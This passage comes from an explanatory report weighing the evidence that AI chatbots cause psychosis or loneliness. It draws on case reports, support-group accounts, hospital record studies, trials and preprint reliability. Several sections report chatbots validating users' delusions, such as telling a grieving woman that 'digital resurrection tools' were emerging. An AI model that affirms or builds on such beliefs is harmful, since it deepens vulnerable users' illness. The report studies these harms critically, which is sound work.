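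The timing is consistent with the chatbot playing a part, because the long conversations came before the delusion. But cannabis, lack of sleep or the start of a psychotic illness could each explain the delusion. An assessor can learn little from his recovery, because he lost his phone, began medication and caught up on sleep within the same few days. His relapse is just as hard to interpret, because he stopped the medication at about the time he went back to the chatbot. The case therefore rates as "possible".

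The table shows how different facts would change the rating. Its requirements follow *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* and *The West Africa Lassa fever Consortium pre-positioned protocol*, a trial plan that lists all six categories.

| Category | Main requirements | Facts that would put the accountant here |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, plausible response to stopping, a specific and recognised disorder or effect, and a return on restarting if necessary | Probably none, because psychosis has many causes |
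| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, reasonable response to stopping | He never used cannabis and slept normally, and the belief faded after he gave up the chatbot but before he took any medication |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but other causes could explain it | The case as told |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other causes are plausible | He told his sister about the bank's instructions in December, before he first used the chatbot |
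| Conditional | Assessors need more data and are examining it | The hospital is waiting for his chat logs and a drug test |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information, that nobody can add to or verify | An anonymous message says only that a chatbot made someone's husband ill |

Few chatbot cases will be rated higher than "possible". A course of pills has a dose and a start date, but Morrin and other clinicians describe users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks, so there may be no clear moment to count from. No ethical doctor would send a recovered patient back to a chatbot to see whether the delusion returned. Patients do go back on their own, but the company may have replaced the model by then.

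Published cases have the same difficulties. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. She believed that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. According to UCSF (2026), ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". Her doctors had the chat logs, so they could see what the chatbot contributed. But she had also gone several days without sleep, was taking prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. On the WHO-UMC criteria, her case would probably rate as "possible" too.

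*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. In such a case, an assessor's rating of the chatbot's role depends on how they define the event. Drug use explains the psychosis itself, but the chatbot is a more plausible cause of any later worsening. Anyone who builds an indicator from case reviews should therefore specify which event the assessors are to judge.

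Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* quotes a psychiatrist named Taylor, who has heard of cases in which a delusion faded after the person stopped using the chatbot or asked a different one about the same matter. The second kind of case would be more informative, because a person can switch chatbots without also entering hospital or starting medication. But these accounts are second-hand, and nobody knows how many people switched without improving.

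Ratings also vary with the assessor. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* notes that the WHO-UMC guidance is deliberately not explicit, and that a 2008 review found 34 methods for judging drug reactions but no agreement on the best one. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about the accountant's cannabis use. If both rated every case independently and published how often they agreed, readers could at least see how much the results depended on judgement.

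### Accounts from users, families and the press

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who report harm from chatbots, collected accounts through its website from August 2025 to February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. The group's head is a co-author, but researchers at King's College London did the coding and analysis independently.

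Pairs of raters read the 185 accounts, and a third rater settled disagreements. The raters found delusions in 102 accounts (55.1%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the user's beliefs. Thirty-nine accounts included a hospital admission, and relatives or others reported four suicides.

Before the third rater stepped in, the pairs of raters agreed about delusions 70.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52, which is only moderate agreement. To recognise a delusion, raters need to know how firmly someone held a belief and whether they would consider evidence against it, and a short account may not show either. Agreement was worse (kappa 0.35) on whether the person had developed a new mental illness, which researchers need to know to decide whether chatbots trigger psychosis.

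Users and the people around them also gave very different pictures:

| Feature | Users' own accounts | Accounts by relatives and others |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight into being ill | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Suspected new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

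People experiencing a delusion often don't recognise it, so users may under-report their symptoms. Relatives may also write in mainly about the most severe cases. Part of the difference could come from the forms. The relatives' form included a direct question about isolation but none about earlier diagnoses, which explains the low figure in the last row. The overall share with an earlier mental illness, 32.4%, is therefore probably too low, and some illnesses that relatives described as new may not have been.

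The support group removed contact details before passing on the accounts, which protected people's privacy but left the researchers unable to ask anyone for more information. Only 86 accounts gave a date for when the harm began. Many of the others would be "unassessable" under the WHO-UMC system. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and do not use them to estimate prevalence or argue for a cause.

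News reports are even more selective. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) covers 71 articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Its percentages are shares of articles, so a death that ten outlets covered counts ten times. Among the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital admission. In the Human Line accounts, admissions far outnumbered suicides. Neither ratio describes chatbot harm in general, because newspapers favour deaths and lawsuits, and people who have died cannot submit their own accounts to Human Line.

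Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation for what happened, and only one used police or medical records as evidence. In 38, the person's mental health history was missing or unknown. Hudon still concludes that severe outcomes "appear rare", but articles about people who came to harm can't establish that without a count of the people who were not harmed.

The news reports and the Human Line accounts aren't independent. The same person may appear in both, and news coverage may have prompted some people to write to the support group. Similar stories in both are therefore weaker confirmation than similar results from two separate studies.

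### Psychiatric records in Tennessee and Denmark

Medical records have the advantage that clinicians examined the patients and researchers know how many patients the hospital treated. For the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They discarded records that were not about AI or whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis, which left 73 patients. Three raters read the notes and judged that 28 had AI-associated psychosis and 17 had neutral interactions with AI. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot.

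The final version appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the 28 cases were 0.013% of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026.

The raters also classified the chatbot's role into four categories, which Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) explains in an interview with John Torous, a psychiatrist who helped develop them. As a catalyst, a chatbot triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it. As an amplifier, it worsens existing symptoms. As a co-author, it helps build a story that leads the person towards risky actions, as happened with a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. As an object, the chatbot is itself the focus of the delusion.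 At Vanderbilt, the chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of cases (18 patients) and an object in 21% (six patients), which leaves at most four patients for the other two categories.

These labels depend on when symptoms began, which can be hard to tell. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first episode of psychosis. Only ten patients were outside the amplifier category, so the raters must have judged that at least seven of the first-episode patients were already unwell before the chatbot made things worse. This is possible, because psychosis often starts with months of vague suspicion or confusion. But notes from a hospital admission may not show whether those months came before or after the heavy chatbot use. If the raters had dated the first symptoms a little later, some cases would have moved from amplifier to catalyst. Nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

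First episodes were much less common (29%) among the patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, thinks people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Age could explain part of the difference, since first episodes usually occur in young adults, who probably use chatbots more than older patients.

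For the Danish study, Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". PsyPost reports that the search, which allowed for misspellings, found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed the mental health of 38 patients. The most common problem was worsened delusions, with 11 cases. Other cases involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

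The researchers stress that they have not shown a direct causal link, but the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) lists their study as an event in which chatbot use "directly led to" harm.

The 38 Danish patients are about 0.07% of those screened, more than five times the Vanderbilt share. Much of the gap arises because Vanderbilt's raters looked only for psychosis, whereas the Danish team included any apparent harm to a patient's mental health. The 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions are 0.02% of those screened, much closer to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. This similarity does not strongly support either figure, because both teams could find only what clinicians had written down.

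### Why none of these figures is a population rate

None of the four sources has both the number of users harmed and the total number of users, which researchers need to calculate how often chatbot users come to harm.

| Source | What researchers counted | Total it came from | What they could not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Line | 102 accounts with delusions | 185 accounts of harm | Anyone who did not write in |
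| News articles | 36 cases | Unknown | Cases that reporters never covered |
| Vanderbilt | 28 patients with AI-associated psychosis | 215,712 mental health patients | People outside care, and use that nobody recorded |
| Denmark | 38 patients with apparent harm | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | People outside care, and use that nobody recorded |

The Human Line figure of 55.1% is the share with delusions among people who chose to report harm. If more people with emotional reliance had heard of the form, that share would have been lower, even if nobody's mental health had changed.

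The hospital studies cover a known number of patients, but an unknown number of them used chatbots. Many of the Vanderbilt patients probably never did, particularly those whose care ended early in the study period. Vanderbilt may also be unusual, because its clinicians began the study after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. The Danish figure of 0.07% matches OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania only by coincidence, because the Danish figure is the share of patients with any apparent harm, while OpenAI's is the share of users identified by what they type.

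Hospital figures could be far too low because some chatbot use goes unrecorded. A case enters the count only if a clinician asks about chatbots or the patient mentions them, the patient answers frankly, and the clinician writes it down. Suppose chatbots came up with 20% of affected patients, 50% of those patients were frank, and clinicians recorded 80% of what they heard. The records would then contain 8% of true cases, and Vanderbilt's 28 cases would represent 350. With higher rates of 50%, 80% and 90%, the records would contain 36% of true cases, and the 28 would represent about 78. Patients may also admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they discussed, which *The Parallel Consultation* describes as missing clinical evidence.

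Østergaard calls his cases "the tip of the iceberg", and he is probably right that the records miss many patients. But they may also include some whose chatbot use made no difference to their illness. His group found that notes about harmful chatbot use increased over time. He attributes part of this increase to greater awareness among staff, so it is not a direct measure of growing harm.

The figures also don't show which product is most dangerous. ChatGPT featured in 68.1% of the Human Line accounts and 71.8% of the news articles, and it was the matching search term for 53.6% of Vanderbilt's cases, but it is also the most widely used chatbot. If one product had 500 million users and 100 reports of harm, and another had 10 million users and 10 reports, the first would account for 91% of the reports, but the second would have five times as many per user. Searching medical notes for "ChatGPT"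 by name can also inflate ChatGPT's share, because the search may miss a note that mentions only Replika.

### Trigger, amplifier or current theme

Clinicians disagree about what role chatbots play in these cases. One possibility is that chatbots trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The woman Pierre and colleagues describe could be an example, as could some of Vanderbilt's first-episode patients. Torous accepts that this could happen but considers it very rare and hard to prove. After reading the news reports, he expected a wave of patients at his clinic in Boston, but it never came. Its absence is weak evidence against a real harm, because at Vanderbilt's rate a clinic with 2,000 patients would record about 0.3 cases on average in more than three years.

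There is more support for the view that chatbots amplify an existing illness. Amplification was the most common rating at Vanderbilt, and it fits Østergaard's argument that chatbots strengthen delusions by validating them. Chatbots could also amplify an illness in other ways. The Harvard Gazette gives Torous's example of a patient who is managing a mental illness well until a pretend romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night and they withdraw from other people.

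Sceptics suspect that AI is often just the current theme of delusions that would have arisen anyway. Caldwell and Ho (2025) point out in *Machine madness* that delusions often reflect what the wider society is preoccupied with. People have long believed that the radio or television was talking to them, and no one concludes that television causes psychosis. The best evidence for the sceptics' view is the 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Their cases suggest that AI can feature in a delusion without any conversation, though some of these patients may have used chatbots without telling anyone. The cases don't show that conversations are harmless to people who do have them, and Torous himself notes that a chatbot, unlike a television, answers the user.

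Each explanation may be true of different patients. To separate them, researchers need to find out what would have happened without the chatbot, and the explanations make different predictions about this:

| Observation | Trigger | Amplifier | Theme only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases among heavy users, compared with similar people who don't use chatbots | More, even after many years | Perhaps more at first, but similar in the long run | No difference |
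| Severity and relapses in people who are already ill | No clear prediction | Worse during heavy use | No difference |
| Symptoms when the person stops using the chatbot and nothing else changes | May fade or continue | Ease | Continue, perhaps with a new theme |
| Order of events in chat logs and medical history | No symptoms before heavy use | Symptoms first, then worsening with use | Symptoms first, then the same course whatever the chatbot says |

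The possibility in the first row takes the longest to test. If chatbots only bring forward an illness that was coming anyway, heavy users will have more new cases for a while, just as they would if chatbots were a trigger. The difference appears later, when the comparison group catches up if the illness was only brought forward. A six-month study would be too short to distinguish the two.

Chat logs could help establish the order of events sooner. UCSF Magazine describes a study that invites psychiatric patients to submit their logs so that researchers can compare them with what clinicians know about the patients' mental health. If a patient wrote about secret messages before the chatbot said anything encouraging, the chatbot did not start that belief. But early psychosis may itself lead people to use chatbots more, and a study of patients alone can't show how many people had similar conversations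 and stayed well. Researchers would also need logs from healthy users, and ideally both groups' logs would date from before the patients fell ill.

Hospitals could start testing the theme explanation with records they already hold, by counting all admissions for delusions, not just those that mention AI. If AI only supplies a theme, delusions about AI should replace delusions about other things, and the total should stay roughly level. If the total rose most in the groups that took up chatbots fastest, that would be evidence against the theme explanation, provided drug use and access to care had not changed in those groups.

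## How much weight one study can bear

Loneliness is far more common than psychosis, so it is easier to study. Several teams have tested whether chatbots ease or worsen it, and their results conflict. Part of the conflict comes from chance, which tends to inflate the first striking result on any question.

### Why first results are often too large

Suppose that using a companion chatbot makes people lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. The OpenAI and MIT trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and one standard deviation was 0.77 points. On that scale, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would be less than a tenth of a point.

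If a team randomly assigns 200 people to use a chatbot and 200 to go without, the standard error is about 0.10. The standard error is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true value when only chance separates them.

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this team, that means an estimate of at least 0.196, about twice the true effect. The study's power, or its chance of getting a significant result, is only 17%. If many teams ran the same study, the significant results would average about 0.25, or 2.5 times the true effect. The other results would average 0.07, which is closer to the true effect, but journals and newspapers are less likely to report them.

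The exaggeration shrinks as studies become larger relative to the effect:

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average overstatement among significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 85% | 1.1 times |

This can happen without anyone cheating, just because people pay more attention to significant results. The problem gets worse if a team measures several outcomes and leads with the most striking one.

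### Shrinking an estimate

A reader can partly correct for this by combining the study's estimate with a prior, which is a statement of how large the effect was likely to be before anyone saw the result. Suppose the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so that the true effect probably lies between −0.20 and 0.20. The combined estimate is a weighted average:

weight on the study = prior SD² ÷ (prior SD² + standard error²)

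combined estimate = weight × study's estimate + (1 − weight) × centre of the prior

For an estimate of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.10, the weight is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or one half. This adjustment, called shrinkage, gives a combined estimate of 0.125, much closer to the true 0.10 in the example. The 95% range around the new estimate runs from −0.01 to 0.26, so a small benefit is still just possible.

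The answer depends on the prior:

| Prior centre | Prior standard deviation | Combined estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.125 | −0.01 to 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.04 to 0.31 |

People will disagree about which row to use. A developer may favour the first, because a narrow prior around zero shrinks most findings of harm almost to nothing. A clinician who has treated isolated users may object that centring the prior on zero assumes the product is safe, but it treats harm and benefit as equally likely, which is reasonable when short experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. Some statisticians reject priors altogether because two analysts with different priors can reach different answers from the same data.

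The people who maintain a framework can answer much of this criticism by choosing the prior before they see the study's result, explaining where it came from, and publishing the conclusion under two or three alternative priors. If the conclusion changes with the prior, the study was too weak to settle the question. Earlier studies of similar questions are the best source for a prior, but their published effects may be inflated too, which would make a prior based on them too wide.

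*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares AI that seeks a relationship with the user with AI that avoids one. After a month, the difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). This supports a narrow prior for the effect of a chatbot's manner over a month, but it is a poor guide to what years of heavy use might do.

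Shrinkage corrects for chance error, not bias. An estimate from a survey of a million users would have a tiny standard error, so it would barely shrink, even if the whole association arose because lonely people chat more.

### Trials that assigned people to chatbots

Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but no group went without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or a holiday could explain the fall.

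The randomised comparisons concern voice and topic. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people in both voice groups ended slightly less lonely than those who typed (p = 0.005 and p = 0.02), and people given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose freely (p = 0.02). A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The team made four such comparisons on each of four outcomes. The simplest correction for 16 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003, and none of the loneliness results meets that threshold.

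Another weakness was that the team adjusted for how long people chatted, which the assigned condition affected. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people who typed. Adjusting for something that the assignment changed can undo the balance that randomisation created. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. Anyone who had built an indicator around text or voice use because of the first version would have had to reconsider it.

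The finding that remained after revision is the correlation between longer use and greater loneliness, less socialising and more dependence on ChatGPT. The p-values in the first version were below 0.0001, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but reverse causation is a likely explanation. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and chatted more in the third. The team adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that doesn't rule out this possibility.

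These were also light users. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, the average answer fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes" a day.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They checked dated screenshots to confirm participation. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. People in the Replika group reported a greater wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

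People who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their social lives more. Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern, but these people mostly described the effect as good, and their social health scores showed no corresponding change. Researchers could use this finding to choose whom to study next, but it can't establish that seeing the chatbot as humanlike caused the effect, because people weren't randomly assigned to see it that way.

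A third trial, reported in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it.

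The trial's set-up may partly explain why texting a stranger eased loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the student pairs first met briefly in person and that most participants were not very lonely to begin with. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the researchers caution that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

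Two earlier experiments were more favourable to chatbots. In the seven-day study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a session and fell by about 7.6 points after it. But loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, perhaps because the researchers' daily check-ins made people feel cared for. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, by one of the same researchers, acknowledges that the relief did not build up from session to session. It also describes a six-week trial in which a wellness companion reduced students' loneliness compared with no intervention. Taking part in a study can itself feel supportive, so this comparison may overstate the chatbot's benefit.

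### Studies that followed users for a year

Trials lasting a few weeks can't show whether months of AI use reduce the time people spend with others. In a panel study, researchers survey the same people repeatedly, which lets them see whether AI use or time with others tends to change first.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four countries over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys and 979 answered all four. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose use increased also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

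The second result appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection. The single question might capture something that the broader measure dilutes, or the result might be due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

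The study also did not examine heavy companion use specifically. In any one survey, only 26–30% of participants used chatbots socially, and "social" use included asking for advice about life decisions.

Zhang and colleagues studied companion app users, but their outcome was a wellbeing score that averaged six questions, only one of which was about loneliness. How intensively people used Character.AI at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. The association was indirect, through continued use, with p-values of 0.025, 0.037 and 0.048 for the three kinds of engagement. All three are fairly close to the usual 0.05 cut-off, where estimates are especially likely to be inflated.

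Zhang and colleagues also measured continued use and later wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they could not tell which came first. In a robustness check, they replaced use at follow-up with simulated values for earlier in the year. The association stayed negative, but it weakened as the simulated values moved closer to people's use at the start. One would expect this if people who felt worse in the later months were turning to their companions more, but a harm that takes effect quickly would produce a similar pattern.

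Surveys taken at a single point in time add little here. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that usage did not directly predict loneliness among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) found only a weak association between loneliness and the kind of relationship that 467 people had with an AI. In either survey, harm to some users could have cancelled out benefits to others.

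### Which studies count as replications

The claim at issue is that heavy use of companion chatbots makes people lonelier than light use or none does. It is not enough for a replication to have "chatbots" and "loneliness" in its title. It must compare similar amounts or kinds of use in new people and measure the same outcome as the earlier study over a similar period.

| Study | What researchers compared | Outcome | Bearing on the claim |
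|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, assigned groups | Voice or text, and different topics | Loneliness | A different question |
| Fang and colleagues, time spent | Longer and shorter use, by choice | Loneliness | Tests the association, in light users |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Loneliness | Tests cause, for three weeks of light use |
| Li | Chatbot, human peer or journal | Loneliness | Chatbot against journal tests cause, for two weeks; the peer comparison is a different question |
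| Folk and Dunn | Changes in social use over a year, by choice | Isolation and social connection | Tests the association and which change came first |
| Zhang and colleagues | More and less sustained use, by choice | General wellbeing | A related question |

By this standard, nobody has yet replicated Folk and Dunn's result. The OpenAI and MIT trial gives some support to the association because it also found a correlation between time spent chatting and loneliness, but it covers a month instead of a year and can't show which change came first. Zhang and colleagues provide weaker support because they measured wellbeing, which can be low in people who aren't lonely. In all three studies, people chose how much to chat, so the agreement between the results is only weak evidence that chatbots caused the loneliness.

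The closest thing to a replication is a pair of null results. Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion chatbot with a solitary word game, and Li compared one with a solitary journal. Both studies used a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, and neither found a significant difference in loneliness. Any rating of the claim's certainty would have to account for both results and for how little the participants used the chatbots.

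The newest study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), took the opposite approach: people in the treatment group stopped using AI, and they became less lonely. This bears more directly on harm than a trial that gives people a chatbot for ten minutes a day, because the participants were already in the habit of using AI. It is not a replication either, since it covers AI use in general. Participants knew they had stopped, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. It is also a striking first result, which is good reason to adjust the estimated effect downward until another team repeats the study.

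### Failed replications and studies too small to tell

People often describe any non-significant follow-up as a failure to replicate. Whether it is one depends on the confidence interval. Suppose a first study estimated that chatbots increase loneliness by 0.25 standard deviations, and three invented follow-ups gave these results:

| Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Interpretation |
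|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.26 to 0.36 | Too small to tell, because both 0 and 0.25 remain possible |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.10 | A failed replication, because an effect near 0.25 is very unlikely |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.20 | Some harm is likely, but less than the first study suggested |

Guingrich and Graziano's trial resembles the first row. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the standard error for a simple comparison is about 0.16 standard deviations. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45, but only about a 10% chance of detecting one of 0.10. Li's trial, with about 99 students per group, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.40. Adjusting for participants' initial loneliness could help both trials detect smaller effects, but neither can rule out a small harm, so neither is proof of safety.

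The month-long comparison of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI is closer to the second row. Its interval for social health is narrow enough to make sizeable average harm from the relationship-seeking design unlikely. But a few people could still be harmed without much change in the average. If one user in 50 became worse off by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would change by only 0.02 standard deviations.

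Inflated first results can also lead later studies to miss effects that exist. A team that wanted an 80% chance of confirming an effect of 0.25 would recruit about 250 people per group. If the true effect were 0.125, a trial of that size would reach significance only 29% of the time, so most such trials would appear to contradict a real effect. The team should instead plan around the shrunken estimate, which would require about 1,000 people per group.

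The people who maintain a framework should state in advance the smallest effect that would matter to them, to avoid arguments later. A follow-up study counts against the indicator if its entire confidence interval lies below that value. If the interval includes both zero and that value, the result is inconclusive.

### What one study may do in a framework

A single sound study can justify a provisional indicator, labeled as resting on one finding. Folk and Dunn's panel could support the indicator "a rise in social chatbot use over four months in a person who also reports growing emotional isolation". The entry should give the shrunken estimate beside the published one and mention that the broader measure of connection did not show the same result. The indicator's status should not change until replications are available.

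One study can also narrow an existing indicator. Suppose a framework treats all heavy use of companion apps as a sign of emotional reliance. Zhang and colleagues found that people who engaged more with Character.AI spent less time with others in person, and that this accounted for part of the association between engagement and lower wellbeing. The framework's keepers could reasonably narrow the indicator to heavy use accompanied by a fall in time spent with other people. This fits the definition of emotional reliance better and would flag fewer people who use a companion alongside a full social life. But the keepers should continue to record all heavy users, in case the narrower indicator misses people who already had little contact with others when they started.

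A study that is too weak for either purpose may still justify a new one. The most useful next trial would recruit people who already use companion apps heavily and ask a randomly chosen half to halve their use for three months. Researchers would measure loneliness with the UCLA scale and Folk and Dunn's single question, and check actual use in the apps' logs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, or fewer if they adjusted for loneliness at the start.

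## Preprints, press reports and the wording of citations

Much of the evidence behind harm indicators first appears in preprints, papers that researchers make public before peer review. The OpenAI and MIT trial and the Vanderbilt records study both circulated this way. A framework's maintainers could refuse to cite any study until a journal has accepted it. There is a reasonable argument for this policy, with three premises: peer reviewers catch serious errors, waiting for their verdict does little harm, and citing a preprint gives it unearned authority because readers can't tell it from a reviewed paper. If all three premises hold, a framework should leave preprints out.

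The COVID-19 pandemic tested each premise, because researchers posted hundreds of preprints about treatments and others later checked what became of them.

### How much COVID-19 preprints changed

Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, found 338 studies that had appeared as preprints by mid-August 2020. Journals had published 66 of them by early September. In 36 of those 66 (55%), the results or the abstract's conclusion differed between the first preprint and the article.

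Many of these changes were small. The team called a change in results important if an estimate moved by at least 10% or a p-value crossed 0.05. They applied this test to all 139 studies with more than one version, including revised preprints not yet published in a journal, and found important changes in 29 (21%).

Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, reached a more reassuring result. They compared preprints of 109 randomised trials of COVID-19 drugs with the journal versions, and 81 matched on every outcome examined. Nine had small changes in an estimate, and one trial's effect changed direction. The journal version added outcomes in 14 trials and dropped them in six. No trial's conclusion changed, and no result gained or lost statistical significance.

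The two findings are compatible, mainly because the teams counted different things. Davidson and colleagues left out 13 trials whose preprint gave an interim analysis and whose article gave the final one. If all 13 had counted as changed, the share of trials with altered estimates would have risen from 8% to 18%. Oikonomidi and colleagues kept such studies. In one, the first preprint reported side effects in 24% of patients on a drug combination, from a trial with 44 participants. Three weeks later, when the trial had 86 participants, the figure was 35%. The figure changed because the trial had continued, though the first version did not mention that its results were preliminary.

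The teams also set different thresholds. Oikonomidi and colleagues looked for a change in any outcome, while Davidson and colleagues looked at five, such as death within 28 days. Oikonomidi and colleagues also counted a conclusion as changed if it became more cautious. The most common change they found was a positive conclusion that stayed positive but gained a mention of uncertainty. The type of study probably explains less of the difference in results. In a small subgroup of trials and stronger observational studies, Oikonomidi and colleagues found changes in 15 of 25, a higher rate than in their whole sample.

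The more common danger for a framework is therefore an outdated number, which its maintainers can avoid by recording which version they read. But neither comparison can measure how much bad work peer review keeps out, because both cover only preprints that reached a journal. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that 58% of preprints reach one. The rest include papers that journals rejected for poor methods and some that their authors never submitted.

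### An ivermectin trial and the Surgisphere papers

Ivermectin is an antiparasitic drug that some doctors hoped would treat COVID-19. An Egyptian team led by Elgazzar posted a trial of it on Research Square, a preprint server. Cruciani reports in *Correction* that the server withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021 after receiving evidence of plagiarism and of anomalies in the data.

By then several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, had included the trial. Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington (2022), in *Ivermectin for COVID-19*, separated the trials by quality and reported each result as a risk ratio, the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it. In the trial they considered potentially fraudulent, the ratio was 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35), which would mean 92% fewer deaths. In trials at low risk of bias, it was 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66), which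 is compatible with no effect.

A rough calculation with these two results shows how far one study can move an average. Weighting each result by its precision, as in a basic meta-analysis, gives the suspect trial only 13% of the weight. The trial still lowers the combined ratio from 0.96 to 0.70, which looks like 30% fewer deaths. A reader who saw only the combined figure could not tell that most of the apparent benefit came from one unreliable source.

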